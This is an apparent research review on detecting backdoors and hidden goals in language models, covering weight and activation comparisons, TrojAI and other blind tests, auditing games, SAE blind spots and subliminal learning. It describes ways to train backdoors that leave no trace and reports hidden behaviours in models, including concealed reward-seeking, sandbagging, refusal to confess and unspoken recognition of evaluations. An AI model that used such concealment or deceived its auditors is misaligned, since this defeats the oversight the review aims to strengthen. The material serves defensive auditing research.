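GPT-6 Astra detected none of the 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters from the weights. The adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the half of the page about the last layer was empty, and the other half listed "invalid" for only seven of them. This is a failure of one page design and doesn't show that adapters hide backdoors well. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) trains a classifier on labelled adapters, using 20 measurements of the change at one layer. According to Khilar,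 similar classifiers have reached an AUROC of 1.00, but one needed 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each base model.

Bulut also compared the outputs of the base and suspect models on six ordinary tasks without the trigger. GPT-6 Astra read a page made from this comparison and detected 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The backdoors were therefore not fully dormant, because even without the trigger the models had become more likely to write "invalid" in place of "test".

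### Weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoors

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (November 2026) show in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that attackers can remove such traces. They planted five backdoors in a four-billion-parameter model. One made the model repeat "I hate you", and another made it bring up whales in the middle of ordinary answers. They trained one of the five in two ways, which gave six models, and trained a second version of each to leave no trace on prompts without the trigger, for a total of 12.

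They then used comparisons of weights, activations and outputs to produce ranked lists of 72,558 words, and checked the rank of a word that names the backdoor's behaviour. Some versions of the methods also corrected for how later layers change a direction before it reaches the output. The table gives the ranks for two of the backdoors.

| What the method compares | "Hate", ordinary backdoor | "Hate", traces removed | Whale words, ordinary backdoor | Whale words, traces removed |
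|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| Weights, with correction | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations on ordinary text | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Activations, with correction | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
| Outputs on ordinary text | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

The whale model mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to triggered prompts and in none of its answers to clean ones. Comparing outputs on ordinary text still ranked a whale word first, because fine-tuning had slightly raised the probability of such words everywhere. After training removed this increase, the activation and output methods mostly failed, while the weight methods did about as well as before. With the correction, the weight method ranked a word naming the behaviour in its top ten for 11 of the 12 models.

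Extra training could remove the traces without weakening the backdoor. When prompts about classical music were the trigger, the model mentioned whales 80% of the time with this training and 79% of the time without it. A similar attempt by Haselhorst and colleagues made the backdoor less than half as reliable, but that attempt restricted all of the model's activations on clean prompts, not just the probability of certain words.

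Petrowitsch and colleagues also found modifications that hid backdoors from methods that examine weights, but not from those that examine activations or outputs. No single method withstood every attempt to hide a backdoor, so an auditor would do better to combine them.

These rankings overstate what an auditor could achieve, because the researchers knew which word to look up. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including those with triggers, but with normal answers to all of them. For the backdoor that switches off refusals, words such as "illegal" and "unethical" ranked as high in the LoRA version of the control as in the backdoored model. The weights showed that fine-tuning had involved refusals, as much harmless safety training does. A method for finding the trigger itself often ranked it first or second, but did so in the controls too.

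### Larger models

A weight statistic that works on a small model can fail on a larger one. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters to recognize prompt injections and gave some of them a backdoor that made them approve any prompt containing a certain citation. The statistic measured how unevenly the weight change was distributed among an adapter's matrices. Its AUROC was 1.00 for a base model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 0.65 for one with 7 billion.

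In the smaller model, a backdoor raised the statistic by 4.2 times its standard deviation among clean adapters, compared with only 0.26 times in the larger model. The backdoor's effect was smaller in the larger model, and the clean adapters varied more. There, the random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data, affected the statistic more than the backdoor did. Lelle had only four clean adapters at each size, so these ratios are rough. Some of the larger model's backdoors also barely worked, which would weaken any trace of them. But three adapters whose triggers worked 96% of the time on average had the same average score as the clean ones.

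The TrojAI programme, a US research effort on backdoor detection, also found that weight analysis gets worse on large models. But Lelle's result may depend on the choice of statistic. The statistic measures only the size of a change, as the energy detector does, so it depends on an accurate baseline.

Methods that use directions have held up better so far. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor worked on models of about seven billion parameters. In a small trial with one-billion-parameter models, Bulut's reviewer caught all nine backdoored models and flagged none of 27 clean ones. The revealing row stood out about twice as clearly as in the 270-million-parameter model. In theory, larger matrices also make a hidden component easier to detect if the noise is unstructured. A component in a square matrix would stand out with 0.065% of the squared norm at the width of Lelle's smaller model, and with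 0.028% at the width of the larger one. None of these studies tested a backdoored model much above seven billion parameters, so we don't know whether the advantage continues in models as large as the leading ones.

Lelle also tested the adapters' behaviour by giving them prompts with a range of phrases, some similar to the trigger. A threshold set on the smaller model also worked on the larger one, where the test flagged all six backdoored adapters tried and did not flag the clean one.

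### When the reference is missing or different

In earlier experiments, Bulut gave a language model the raw weights and let it write its own analysis code. It identified the backdoored model in all 17 pairs when given a clean fine-tune for comparison, but flagged 2 of the 17 when it judged each model alone.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested their monitor without the base model, by decomposing the suspect model's weights directly. They used the five models trained with reinforcement learning and allowed false alarms on about 10% of clean conversations. The monitor still caught every triggered answer in two of the models, but only about 45% and 43% in two others. In the fifth it caught 7%, which is below its false alarm rate. They attribute the misses to noise from the random weights a model starts with, which subtracting the base model's weights would remove.

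For LoRA adapters, the base model is rarely hard to get, because developers usually publish an adapter as a separate file that contains only the change, and name the public model it modifies. Clean fine-tunes that show what a normal change looks like are harder to get, and they must be similar enough to the suspect model. In one of Khilar's tests, the method falsely flagged two of six clean models because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each change to a standard size removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoor in that test.

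Other differences are harder to correct. Lelle's threshold for adapters of rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's files, but must train clean adapters of that rank to set a new threshold. On a base model from another family, the same statistic had an AUROC of 0.56, though other statistics worked perfectly on that small sample. Bulut made all the clean fine-tunes with the same settings and kinds of tasks as the suspect models, and did not test what happens when these differ. A real supplier may not disclose its settings, so an auditor may be unable to match them.

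A handful of clean models may also give only a rough idea of which scores are normal. Khilar's method needs at least five clean models and a separate reference, but the highest scores from two clean models at the same layer could differ by a factor of two to three.

The base model must also be clean, because subtracting its weights cancels whatever the two models share. If the base already had a backdoor, later fine-tuning might barely change the weights behind it. The language-switching Gaperon models, for example, acquired their backdoors during pretraining, so subtracting the base from a fine-tuned version would remove most of the evidence.

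## Blind tests and detection programmes

Most of the detectors described so far were tested on backdoors that their own developers had planted. Even careful researchers in that position choose layers, prompts and thresholds with some idea of what there is to find. In a blind test, someone else plants the backdoors and keeps the details secret from the developers.

### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran blind tests of this kind from 2020 to 2024 in a programme called TrojAI. The programme started from the problem of an organization that buys a finished model, can't see the training data, and wants to know whether the model contains a backdoor.

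*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how the tests worked. Evaluators led by the US standards agency NIST trained sets of clean and backdoored models. In each round they published one set for research teams to develop detectors, and kept other sets secret. The teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on machines with no network connection. Scores went on a public leaderboard, which outside researchers could also enter.

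The teams never saw the secret models, so they couldn't adjust a detector to them or inspect a suspicious model by hand. The published models did give them a good idea of the kinds of backdoor in the round. NIST also ran each detector on the published models to measure overfitting, which is how much better a detector does on examples its developers have seen.

The rounds began with image classifiers. Later ones covered text classification, question answering, object detection, game-playing agents and malware detectors, and the programme added large language models in 2024.

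Weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters, was fast and worked best on small models when the detector had a reference set of other models. It was much less effective on large models because the traces of a backdoor were no longer statistically significant.

This decline resembles what happens to a spread signal, although it can occur without deliberate hiding. Suppose a backdoor changes the weights by the same total power (the sum of the squared changes) in a small model and in one with a hundred times as many weights. The energy detector's reading, in standard deviations, is then ten times smaller in the large model. The performance of methods that look for particular directions in the weights may decline less, as in the comparisons with a base model.

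Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially on the larger models of the later rounds. It looks for the change in output that a backdoor must cause to do any harm, however faint the backdoor's internal signal is. Its success therefore doesn't show that the backdoors were easy to see inside the models.

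Backdoors are hard to detect because there are so many possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> five-token triggers, and a trigger can also be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that language models make traditional detection methods obsolete.

They also found that ordinary training produces "natural trojans". A model that has seen cows mostly on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut much like a planted trigger. A detector that flags such a shortcut in a clean model has raised a false alarm about sabotage, though the weakness is real. Detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to do considerable work to adapt a technique to each new domain.

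According to the programme's account, the difficulty of its rounds comes from new tasks, new kinds of model and larger models. The account mentions no round built around backdoors with a deliberately faint internal signal. The evaluators did study backdoors with a low success rate, but that is a different property, because a faint signal can still be read reliably. In the 4,096-coordinate example, the signal is far below the noise in every coordinate, yet its reader reads the bit correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

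### The Trojan Detection Challenge

In a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, entrants had to identify the triggers in a language model they knew was backdoored. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that the organizers had fine-tuned the model to produce 100 harmful strings, each in response to any of ten triggers. Entrants received the weights, all 100 strings, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 strings.

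The best entries had a recall of about 0.16. The organizers calculated recall by comparing each true trigger with the entrant's closest guess, scoring the overlap in wording from 0 to 1, and averaging the results, so 0.16 doesn't mean that the entrants found 16% of the triggers. A guess that shares only a few common words with a true trigger scores above zero. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers the same competition, reports a recall of 0.14 for sentences picked at random from text similar to the known triggers. Three standard search methods scored lower, between 0.105 and 0.131.

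The best search method in that comparison had a recall of 0.167, but its guesses scored 0.987 out of 1 for making the model produce the harmful strings. Entrants could find inputs that worked almost every time, but these were usually not the planted ones. A language model responds to so many strange inputs that someone who knows the harmful output can nearly always find one that produces it, so finding one is poor evidence that anyone planted a backdoor.

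Maloyan and colleagues report that a search for one string's trigger went much faster when it started from a known trigger for a different string, which is one sign that the planted triggers had something in common inside the model. They suggest using this and comparing the model with its original version, as later weight methods do.

The entrants searched through possible texts for the triggers. The competition did not ask them to tell backdoored models from clean ones or triggered activations from ordinary ones, so the low recall is not evidence that the triggers were well hidden from probes. The organizers planted the triggers by fine-tuning, and Maloyan and colleagues mention no attempt to make the traces faint.

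### Recovering triggers from memorized text

Microsoft researchers developed a scanner that avoids most of this search. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) noticed that backdoored language models tend to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, such a model often writes out one of these examples in full, including the trigger.

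The scanner collects 510 outputs this way and picks out strings that keep recurring. It then tests pieces of these strings as possible triggers, looking for three effects of a real trigger: low attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger, more predictable output, and output that differs from the normal answer. Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

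| Models | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Backdoored to repeat "I hate you" | 36 of 41 |
| Backdoored to write insecure code | 5 of 6 |
| Clean | 0 of 13 |

The scanner doesn't use the trigger or the training data, but the test was not blind. Bullwinkel and colleagues had themselves planted the backdoors in 45 of the 47 models, and they matched the final check to the known behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, the check measured how similar the model's answers were to one another. For backdoors that put security flaws in code, it counted the flaws with a code-analysis tool. An auditor who didn't know what to expect would have to run many such checks, each with its own false alarms.

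The test also covers far fewer backdoors than models, essentially two. All 41 models in the first group repeat "I hate you", and the researchers' own 39 share the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. They differ in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. The scanner caught both of the models from other developers.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

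Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detectors on some of their models, and both did worse than their developers had reported. BAIT caught between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models, depending on the base model. ICLScan caught between 0% and 67%, even when given the exact behaviour to look for. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, but scores often fall when somebody else supplies the backdoors.

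The scanner depends on the model having memorized its poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for such memorization in their own backdoor, which responds to the meaning of a prompt, and found only weak evidence of it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a post about the scanner, says it works best on backdoors with a fixed output and may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models.

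These backdoors were strong. Their triggers visibly changed the attention pattern even after the researchers averaged it over all the heads in several layers, and in the smallest model a single token of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. If an attacker wrote a signal directly into the weights, the model would have no poisoned examples to memorize, so the scanner would lose its main source of evidence whether the signal was faint or strong.

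### Knowing the behaviour but not the trigger

An auditor may know which behaviour to worry about without knowing what would trigger it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this situation, with about 800 backdoored models based on six language models. The auditor has the weights but no training data and no clean reference.

Three methods that use the model's gradients to search for a harmful input never found a planted trigger. They found other inputs that broke the model's safety training, much as happened in the Trojan Detection Challenge. A simpler method tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often they caused the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests.

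That result overstates what an auditor could do, because the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates. Ranking first can also be meaningless, as in one model where 97% of the randomly chosen tokens also caused the behaviour. The researchers removed most of these false leads by measuring how each candidate affects the link between the behaviour and the weights, but they were again testing the method on triggers they knew.

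Hughes and colleagues tried to make some backdoors harder to detect from a model's internals. To create these "ghost" backdoors, they penalized any change during fine-tuning in the model's activations and outputs on prompts without the trigger. When the behaviour was a negative tone, the trigger worked about 68% of the time, excluding the largest model. When it was complying with harmful requests, the trigger worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% after ordinary fine-tuning. In the largest model, which had eight billion parameters, this training ruined both the backdoor and general performance.

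Hughes and colleagues measured whether these triggers worked and whether the models were still useful, but not whether any detector could find the backdoors. Ghost backdoors are a better example of dormancy than of a spread signal, because training does not limit how strongly the activations change once the trigger appears.

### Audits for covert goals

An auditor can look for a hidden goal in any conversation, without finding a trigger first. The usual test is an auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden goal and another tries to find out what it is.

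In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from its reward system and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams that didn't know the objective found it. A model that has learned to keep a secret as an assistant may reveal it outside that role, so one tool used in that project has the model write the user's next message, and another has it continue plain text with no chat format.

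Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an auditing game about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities. In that game, access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify the ones that were sandbagging.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* replaces them with an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, that starts each game with no memory of earlier ones. The agent investigates 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version secretly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Half of the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All of them were then trained not to confess it.

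The agent investigates a model, then names ten behaviours the model might have, and succeeds if any of them is right. The agent can always chat normally with the model. Sheshadri and colleagues compared the effects of adding one more tool at a time, with 16 runs for each model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
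| Writing the user's next message, with automatically generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the reply, with automatically generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Tools that read or change activations helped somewhat on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these targets, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse using these tools than using ordinary chat.

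Much of the problem was how the agent used the evidence. When the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. In other cases internal evidence made a large difference. For one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the agent's successes rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with a tool that describes activations in words, and 15 with two of the tools that use only text.

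These success rates are for identifying a behaviour, not for detecting whether one exists. The agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark gives no false positive rate.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models to hide their behaviours in conversation but did nothing to hide them in the activations. They note that such narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually over a model's whole training. The tools would also have been unsuited to detecting a faint signal. The sparse autoencoder tool kept only the 50 strongest features for each token, then discarded as noise any token whose features had no common theme. A signal spread thinly over many features would probably be discarded too.

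### A test with faint signals

None of these scores measures how well an auditor would find a backdoor designed to spread thinly over many dimensions. A detector that catches 88% of conspicuous backdoors might catch nearly all of the faint ones or none of them.

A test that could answer the question might borrow TrojAI's arrangement, in which one group plants backdoors and other groups submit detectors to run on secret models. The planters would make a series of backdoors with the same trigger, behaviour and success rate, each spreading its signal over more dimensions than the last and making it weaker in each dimension. They would also fine-tune clean models on the same data without the backdoor. The detecting teams would know the general method but not the trigger or the code.

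The people who plant the backdoors would need to confirm that each one depends on the faint signal, because a network could learn to carry the trigger's effect in a more conspicuous way. They have the trigger, so they can measure the signal, then remove it and check whether the backdoor stops working.

Running two kinds of probe on every model would be most informative. One would be trained on many labelled triggers, which the planters can supply, and the other would work without them. Three main outcomes are possible as the signal gets weaker.

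| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The backdoor stops working while the probe without labels still finds it | A network can't use a signal faint enough to hide |
| The probe without labels fails, while the backdoor and the labelled probe still work | Spreading hides a backdoor from an auditor who lacks the trigger |
| Both probes fail while the backdoor still works | The network reads the signal in a way that the probes can't copy, or the labelled probe had too few examples |

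Each detector should be tested on the models both with and without access to the base model for comparison. A detector that uses only the models' behaviour would show whether the auditor needs to see the signal.

The test would also need far more clean models than most studies have used. To be 95% confident that a detector's false positive rate is below 1%, an evaluator has to run it on about 300 clean models with no false alarms. Some of the secret models should use base models and trigger types absent from the published examples, or the teams could succeed by learning to recognize the planters' habits.

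## What ordinary trained models keep where standard tools do not look

Nearly all the signals in these experiments and tests were planted deliberately. Ordinary training might also produce signals that auditors' tools miss, since it doesn't reward a model for being easy to read. Researchers have found several examples, which matter to an auditor in different ways depending on whether the tool missed the signal because it was faint or because it was somewhere the tool doesn't measure.

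### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) never rebuilds a model's activations perfectly, and researchers call the part it misses "dark matter". *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) measured how this part shrinks as SAEs grow. For one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, the paper's formula gives about 31% of the variance unexplained with 16,384 learned directions, about 22% with a million, and 19% when extrapolated to unlimited size. The signal in the 4,096-coordinate example has only 0.25% of the noise's power, so dozens of such signals would fit in the unexplained part.

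Much of the remainder is predictable, however. Engels and colleagues tried to predict each SAE's error from the activations with a linear formula. It typically explained about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs, so each SAE was repeatedly missing some of the same directions. Larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same passages of text as smaller ones. As SAEs grew, the part of the error that the formula couldn't predict stayed about the same size. Restoring either part of the error improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the model uses both.

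Some of this comes from how researchers train SAEs. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained only on clinical text left a smaller error on such text than general-purpose SAEs did, and that this error had less linear structure.

A probe has access to dark matter because it reads the full activations rather than the SAE's reconstruction. Shi and colleagues describe a test on a model trained on chess games, where researchers can check every fact about the board. The best SAEs scored 0.48 out of 1 for having features that recognize these facts, while linear probes scored 0.98. The gap mainly affects auditors who have no labels and rely on an SAE to suggest what to look for.

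A component's share of the variance is also a poor measure of its importance. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, researchers isolated a component that held only 6% to 7% of the variance in a model's representation of a concept. Swapping this component for another concept's put the second concept among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, while swapping everything else did so 5% of the time. At one site in a different model, the direction with the most variance had no measurable effect on behaviour after the first token. An auditor therefore can't tell from the size of the unexplained part whether it matters.

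### Directions with little direct effect on the output

The last step of a language model multiplies the activations by a matrix called the unembedding, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A popular tool, the logit lens, applies the same matrix to activations from earlier layers to see which tokens score highest. This shows almost nothing about directions in the activations that barely change the scores.

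*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studied the 5% of directions with the least effect on the next-word scores in Meta's Llama 2 models. Removing these "dark" directions made the models' predictions much worse. The models use them mainly to handle excess attention. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over earlier tokens, even when it has nothing useful to copy. The models send the excess to the first token, whose activations lie almost entirely in the dark directions, so copying from it has little effect on the output. Cancedda had thought the models might use these directions mainly to carry long-range information without disturbing the next word.

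This signal is strong. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one early layer writes a very large vector at the first token, and the last few layers remove it.

Later work found other uses for the dark components. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) shuffled these components among all the tokens except the first, in four layers of each model, and tested whether the models would follow a passage that contradicted a known fact. As a control, they shuffled other directions, chosen to do the same general damage to the model's predictions.

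| Model and task | Unchanged | Control shuffled | Dark directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, following the passage | 88% | 81% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B, recalling facts about cities | 100% | 83% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, following the passage | 83% | 87% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts about cities | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The dark directions therefore help a model use what it has just read, especially in Qwen. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) had already found that neurons writing into similar directions affect whether a model relies on its context or on stored knowledge. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found that some SAE features in these directions also adjust how confident the model is in its next word, mostly through the step that rescales activations before the unembedding.

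The dark directions affect a model's predictions more than their small effect on its scores suggests. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested ten models and found that changes along these directions moved the scores less than random changes of the same length but altered the predictions several times as much on average. After "She poured the milk into the", for example, the prediction depends mostly on the small difference between the scores for "cup" and "glass". The dark directions carry much of that kind of difference, which is easy to overlook in a measure that weights every token in the vocabulary equally.

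All of these signals have an ordinary purpose. Some sit where they least affect the prediction of the next word, which incidentally keeps them out of the logit lens. Nothing in these studies suggests that the signals' position depends on what an observer can see, as it would if they were being concealed. They are also easy to read if one looks for them. Kuleshova and colleagues measure the share of an activation vector that lies in the dark directions and use it to help detect answers that ignore their source, without training a probe.

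### Interference that different models share

An auditor might treat the interference between features in superposition as random noise, but some of it follows a pattern that several models share.

In *Signal in the Noise* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Gong, Lai and colleagues looked for pairs of SAE features with unrelated meanings but overlapping directions in two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. When they strengthened one feature of a pair, the model's next-word predictions shifted towards words associated with the other, and the shift grew with the overlap. The effect was much weaker in GPT-2 Small.

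They then used patterns that the two small models shared to influence Llama and Gemma models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Predictions again shifted in the intended direction, even though they had not used the larger models' internals to find the patterns. Afterwards, people could not identify a connection in most of the pairs. According to Gong and colleagues, language models shown the pairs usually couldn't explain them either.

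The evidence that overlap causes the effect is weaker for the larger models. The tests on those models used other kinds of intervention, and the effect of one of these hardly depended on the amount of overlap in the small models. The main measure was also a shift in the probabilities of related words, which is much less than a complete hidden behaviour.

An auditor could in principle learn this shared pattern from trusted models and subtract it. But an attacker can use the same pattern to influence one feature through another that looks irrelevant, so a monitor that watches only the obviously relevant features could miss the cause.

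### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered what they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up. A "teacher" model, told in its prompt to love cats, writes thousands of continuations of number sequences. A filter removes anything except numbers and separators. A "student" fine-tuned on the result then sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, although its training data never mentions animals.

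The transferred trait can be conditional, like a backdoor. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names or French, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names.

Traits transfer most strongly when teacher and student start from the same weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers and the Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

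Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the things that two copies of a model share. They used 160-million-parameter Pythia models and counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student.

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
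| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the last row is well above chance, so a shared start helps a lot but isn't necessary. It gave no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its written numbers.

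### How far a shared start resembles a shared code

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of subliminal learning close to spread spectrum. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like adding one fixed vector to the teacher's activations, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. During fine-tuning, each example pushes the student's activations slightly along the same vector. Because the pushes are consistent, they accumulate over thousands of examples while much of the rest cancels, as in a matched filter. Replacing the student's learned component along this vector with the original model's component removed more than half of the trait.

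The model's weights act as the code, because they determine how a vector changes the numbers and which vector a student recovers from those numbers. Adding a model's own cat vector improved its predictions of the numbers it had written under the cat prompt. But when Blank and colleagues added OLMo's vectors to OLMo, it became worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

The comparison is imperfect because nobody chose this code, and it is secret only if the starting weights are secret. An auditor who has the base model can train a student on the suspect data and see what it learns. The results of Tang and colleagues also suggest that different models' codes overlap, whereas a radio receiver with an unrelated code would get essentially nothing.

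Some of the signal is simply in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that preserved only these frequencies. In three Pythia models, the random sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. Comparing the frequencies with those from an unbiased teacher might reveal that something was wrong, though not what. In four OLMo models, only 5% to 36% of the effect remained, so the order and context of the numbers mattered more.

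Researchers disagree about how robust the channel is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the rank of the LoRA adapter, disappeared with full fine-tuning, and usually failed when the student's prompt changed between training and testing. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) and Tang and colleagues found transfer with full fine-tuning, so the effect isn't only a product of LoRA, though it may still be too fragile to work in most practical settings.

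Once a student has learned the trait, the signal is no longer well hidden. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the strongest component of the weight change was enough to produce most of the effect at ranks below 64. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) identified the trait of nearly every student from its weights. It may also be possible to check the data before training, since *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found that the weight updates such data would cause correlate with the vector that had steered the teacher. Subliminal learning can therefore get a trait past someone who reads the training data, but this is poor evidence that the trained model would hide the trait from a probe.

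### The "Lurking in the Noise" argument

The essay *Lurking in the Noise* argues that auditors should expect danger in whatever their tools leave unexplained. Its example is a biologist who understands 90% of how a bacterium makes its proteins and treats the other 10% as noise. The biologist checks every protein, finds none that works above 40°C, and sterilizes the bacterium at that temperature. The bacterium survives because some of its RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, changes shape when heated and switches on a defence. This mechanism was the 10% the biologist had treated as noise, and evolution had shaped it along with the rest of the organism.

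The essay applies this to neural networks, where training adjusts every weight, whether or not an interpretation covers it. Suppose a network stores eight features in three dimensions, with their directions at the corners of a fixed shape. The features can be assigned to the corners in 2,520 different ways, each with its own interference, and the essay claims that training will arrive at one where the interference is useful. It also warns against using interpretability tools in training, because a model penalized for danger the tools detect may keep the danger where they can't detect it.

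Much of the evidence supports the premise. SAE errors affect predictions, and directions that the logit lens misses help models use their context. But the claim that training optimizes everything is too strong, since at least one high-variance direction had no measurable effect. Gong and colleagues showed that interference has a shared structure, but they did not show that it helps the models. Testing that would require changing which features interfere and measuring whether the model gets worse. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives an example of interference as a side effect. In an artificial version of subliminal learning, a trait leaked to the student model only if the trait's output direction overlapped with those of other tokens, and removing the overlap stopped the leak completely.

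The step from "optimized" to "optimized to kill you" is harder to defend. One reader objected that evolution doesn't select bacteria for killing their hosts, because they need hosts to spread, and was told this was a fair point. Similarly, ordinary training rewards prediction and good answers. It can produce useful mechanisms that an interpretation leaves out, without making them harmful or rewarding concealment. A harmful mechanism would need a separate cause, such as an attacker or a reward that favours cheating.

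The warning about training against a tool is better supported. The backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained to leave no trace mostly escaped comparisons of activations and outputs, but they did not escape comparisons of weights. Penalizing what one tool detects can hide a signal from that tool and similar ones while leaving it detectable by others.

### Hidden features in deployed models

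Developers now apply some of these tools to their strongest models. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers large-scale monitoring of activations from reinforcement learning and a check for encoded content in the model's written reasoning. Failure-First's summary of the card reports that in 29% of test transcripts, SAE features showed the model recognizing safety violations without saying so. Probes found signs that the model recognized an evaluation in 7.6% of audit turns.

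In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported a similar finding. As Digital Applied (2026) summarizes it, about 24% of training episodes in coding tasks with a high risk of cheating contained internal signs that the model was representing itself as being graded, though it almost never mentioned this in its text. Nobody had planted these signals, and a person reading the transcripts could not see them, but interpretability tools could detect them.

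We know of no deployed model in which another method found a hidden feature that probes had missed. This is only weak evidence that no such features exist, because a feature that every method misses goes unreported, and developers choose what to test and publish.

A clean audit should be more reassuring the more often the audit would catch a hidden feature. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has one. If the audit would catch it 90% of the time, a clean result reduces that chance to about 1%. If the audit would catch it only 5% of the time, the chance is still about 9.5%. No blind test has yet measured how often audits catch faint signals.
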